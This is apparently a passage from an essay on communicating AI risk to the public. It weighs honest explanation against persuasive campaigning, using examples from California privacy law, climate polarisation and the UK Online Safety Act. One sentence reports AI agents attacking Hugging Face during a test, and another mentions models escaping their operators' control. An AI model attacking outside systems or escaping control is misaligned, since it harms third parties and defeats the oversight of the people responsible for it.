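California's privacy law shows what a deliberate campaign can achieve. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, began to worry about data privacy after talking to a Google engineer. He spent nearly $3.5 million to put an initiative on the November 2018 ballot, according to CapRadio's *How One California Voter Conquered the Trillion Dollar Tech Industry* (2018). The initiative would have let people find out what information companies held about them and who received it. It would also have made companies liable for more data breaches, according to the California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Establish New Consumer Privacy Rights* (2018).

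Mactaggart promised to withdraw the initiative if the state passed a similar bill by the deadline. Capitol Weekly reported that lawmakers received the final version only a day beforehand and approved it 69–0 and 36–0. They had good reason to hurry, since a law that voters pass directly is usually harder for the legislature to amend.

The campaign depended on one rich man's money and on a state constitution that lets voters make laws themselves, a threat that neither Congress nor the British Parliament faces. Passing the law quickly also caused problems. Nicole Ozer of the American Civil Liberties Union called it "hastily drafted" and said it failed to provide the protections people wanted, as quoted in IAPP's *California passes landmark privacy legislation*. Legislators soon agreed a first round of amendments. The campaigners knew this would happen when they gave up the initiative, according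 to IAPP's *Will CaCPA's originators regret their deal with the CA legislature*.

Voters strengthened the law through another initiative in 2020, so accepting a flawed first version turned out reasonably well. This is less reassuring for frontier AI, because a fix that takes two years may come too late if the harm is irreversible.

### The case for understanding

People who favour explanatory messages point out that the public would bear many of the burdens. Someone who may have to show identification to use a model, or manage without AI services for a week, should be told what they would give up and why. A person who signs a campaigner's petition without being told about these burdens has hardly consented to them.

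Nearly all experts agree that smoking is harmful, so an anti-smoking campaign that omits the other side hides very little. A one-sided campaign about AI risk would hide more, because experts disagree about how dangerous AI is and how much risk is worth taking for its benefits. Knowing a lot about machine learning doesn't entitle anyone to answer the second question for everybody else.

An informed public can also correct a mistaken policy. Suppose a government restricts access to a model that is good at hacking, and six months later anyone can download an equivalent. People who know the restriction was only meant to allow time for installing patches can ask whether it still helps, while those who have only heard that the model is dangerous may want to keep the restriction indefinitely.

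#### Fiorino's three reasons

In 1990 Daniel Fiorino set out three reasons for involving the public in decisions about risk, which he called normative, instrumental and substantive.

The normative reason for involving the public is that leaving such decisions to experts conflicts with democratic ideals, even if the experts would choose well. This supports mobilising people as well as explaining the risks to them, because people who petition or protest are taking part in a decision. But it counts against campaigns that tell people what to demand while hiding the facts they need to judge the demand.

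The instrumental reason for involving the public is that it makes decisions more legitimate and improves the results. People might accept an identity check more readily if a citizens' panel helped design it. But an official who only wants acceptance may consult people after making the decision. Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues interviewed professionals who organise participation in environmental policy and found that most of their reasons were instrumental or legal. They argue that conflicting reasons for participation help explain why it so often disappoints.

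The substantive reason is that lay people's judgements about risk can be as sound as experts'. After the Chernobyl disaster, rain left radioactive caesium on the hills of Cumbria in northern England. In June 1986 the government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there, expecting to lift the restrictions within three weeks. Scientists had assumed the soil would lock up the caesium, as clay does, but the grass kept absorbing it from the hills' acid, peaty soil. Some restrictions lasted until 2012. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that the scientists had ignored much of what they knew about the land and their sheep.

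Nurses and shopkeepers could likewise tell planners what happens when computer systems fail. They know much less about whether a model could escape its operators' control, so the substantive reason for consulting them is weaker for the most extreme risks.

Mobilisers reasonably reply that waiting until the public understands AI is also a choice, and one that favours companies that would rather have no rules. They add that nobody asked the public to consent to ever more capable models. This justifies asking people to act before they know everything, but not misleading them.

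### Leading with jobs and children

Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to lead with concerns about jobs and children, then connect them to rules that also protect against catastrophe. They think politicians won't act against entrenched interests unless people mobilise over everyday harms, but they don't consider this mobilisation sufficient.

This is fair if the nearer harm is real, the proposed law would reduce it, and the campaigner is open about what else the law is for. For example, a campaign could say:

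> Teenagers have died after confiding in chatbots. We want independent experts to test every powerful model before release, checking whether it could harm children or help someone with hacking or biological weapons. Testing would delay some useful products.

A parent who has never thought about biological weapons can support this for their own reasons and still know what they are signing. They could rightly feel cheated by a petition headed "Protect our children" that also called for a halt to all training of larger models. A campaign that promoted a training pause as a way to save jobs would mislead people if it didn't mention that existing models could keep replacing workers.

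Some of the paper's own advice comes close to misleading people. Trippenbach and colleagues note that a tragic case can lead people to overestimate how common such cases are, but still consider these stories relevant to raising salience, however common the harm is. It is unfair to rely on readers drawing a false conclusion, even from a true story. Campaigners can avoid this by adding that such deaths seem to be rare, or that nobody has reliable figures.

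#### Would the laws reduce frontier risk?

That depends on which rule the campaign wins. The table gives a rough assessment:

| Rule | Effect on the nearer harm | Effect on frontier risk |
|---|---|---|
| Age limit for chatbots | Protects some children | Almost none |
| Retraining for people who lose their jobs | Helps some workers | None |
| Tests before release for harm to children | Finds some dangerous chatbots | Little, unless the tests also cover abilities such as hacking |
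| Independent audits of AI companies | May reveal that a company ignored complaints | May also reveal poor security around its models |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Lets staff report harm to users | Lets staff report hidden dangers too |
| Liability for harm | Gives families a way to claim damages | Some, though no company could pay for a catastrophe |

Tests before release also can't prevent harm that happens earlier. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

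California adopted both kinds of law in 2025. SB 243 requires companies with companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, but it does nothing about weapons or loss of control. SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. SB 53 passed even though very few voters considered AI a top problem, so mass mobilisation may not be strictly necessary. But it was weaker than a bill the governor had vetoed the year before, which is roughly what Culpepper's theory predicts for issues that get little public attention.

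Britain's Online Safety Act is a more encouraging precedent for leading with nearer harms. Molly Russell was 14 when she died in 2017, after seeing a lot of material about self-harm and suicide online. Her father's campaign helped build support for the Act, which also covers many other online harms and lets the regulator update its codes without a new act of parliament. But the law's scope mostly widened from one kind of online content to others. A regulator would need very different staff and powers to test whether a model can help design a virus.

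Leading with harm to children could also provoke opposition. Trippenbach and colleagues warn that the industry might portray concern about AI as a moral panic, which would be easier if campaigners had exaggerated how often chatbots harm children.

### What happens if AI divides the parties

Climate change shows how an issue can become partisan. In the late 1990s, about half of both Republicans and Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. A decade later, about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about four in ten Republicans did. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, who studied decades of news coverage, argue that Republicans were partly reacting against the Democratic politicians they kept hearing talk about the issue. If so, prominent supporters can damage a cause by making it look as if it belongs to one party.

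Once people have taken sides, scandals have much less effect. In 2015 journalists revealed that ExxonMobil's scientists had modelled global warming since the late 1970s, while the company spent decades casting doubt on it. Prospect reports that the revelation had no visible effect on American climate policy. Culpepper and Lee think this was because most Americans had already made up their minds, whereas few had firm opinions on financial regulation in 2010. In their 2023 survey of 36,000 people in four countries, Americans held typical views on climate change but were unusually certain that they understood the issue.

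A new and complicated issue can divide people along party lines too. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, 31% of Democrats blamed a lack of regulation, compared with 14% of Republicans. The founder was a prominent donor to the Democrats, which made it easier for Republicans to see the collapse as one man's wrongdoing.

AI is less polarised so far, with roughly half of each party more concerned than excited about it. But the parties have begun to diverge on how serious the risks are and whether to trust AI companies. To keep the gap from widening, campaigners could recruit speakers from both parties and choose their themes carefully. In the American message test, messages about children appealed across party lines, while those about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people. Messages about environmental harm did best in the British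 trial, but in the US they could tie AI to a cause that many Republicans already associate with Democrats.

Explaining the science better may not prevent polarisation. Dan Kahan and colleagues found in 2012 that Americans with different cultural values disagreed more about climate risks if they knew more science and were better with numbers. Knowledgeable people may be better at defending what their side believes. Anyone who waits to explain AI risk until the subject has become partisan will probably face the same problem.

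### Combining persuasion and explanation

A cautious communicator could use persuasion only for actions that take little effort or money and that nearly all experts recommend, such as installing updates, and simply explain everything else. Hardly anyone could call this manipulative. But because individuals can do so little about the most extreme risks, the communicator would ask the least of the public on those risks.

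Campaigners could argue for any measure they believe in, provided they state its drawbacks, the uncertainty and the best argument against it. The objection is that their opponents won't follow the same rule. Since one-sided messages sometimes win more support, as Kerr and colleagues found, an honest campaigner could lose a close vote to a less honest lobby.

Another approach is to divide the work, so that governments and scientists explain the risks while campaign groups mobilise the public. Each group could then do what it does best, and people would have somewhere to check a campaigner's claims. In practice the roles overlap, because laboratories both publish research and lobby, and scientists sign open letters. If a campaign exaggerates, people may stop believing the scientists it quotes as well as the campaign.

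Some of the disagreement would matter less if campaigners asked only for measures that help people make a better decision later, such as independent tests, incident reports or a citizens' panel. Someone who opposes a pause could still support these measures. But a company could back a reporting rule to avoid a stricter one. And if a dangerous system is only a year or two away, reporting on it won't stop it.

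Communicators could explain the risks in normal times and persuade only in an emergency, as health agencies try to do. This rule works for a hurricane because everyone can see it coming. But people who think AI could cause human extinction within a few years believe the emergency has already started, so it wouldn't restrain them.
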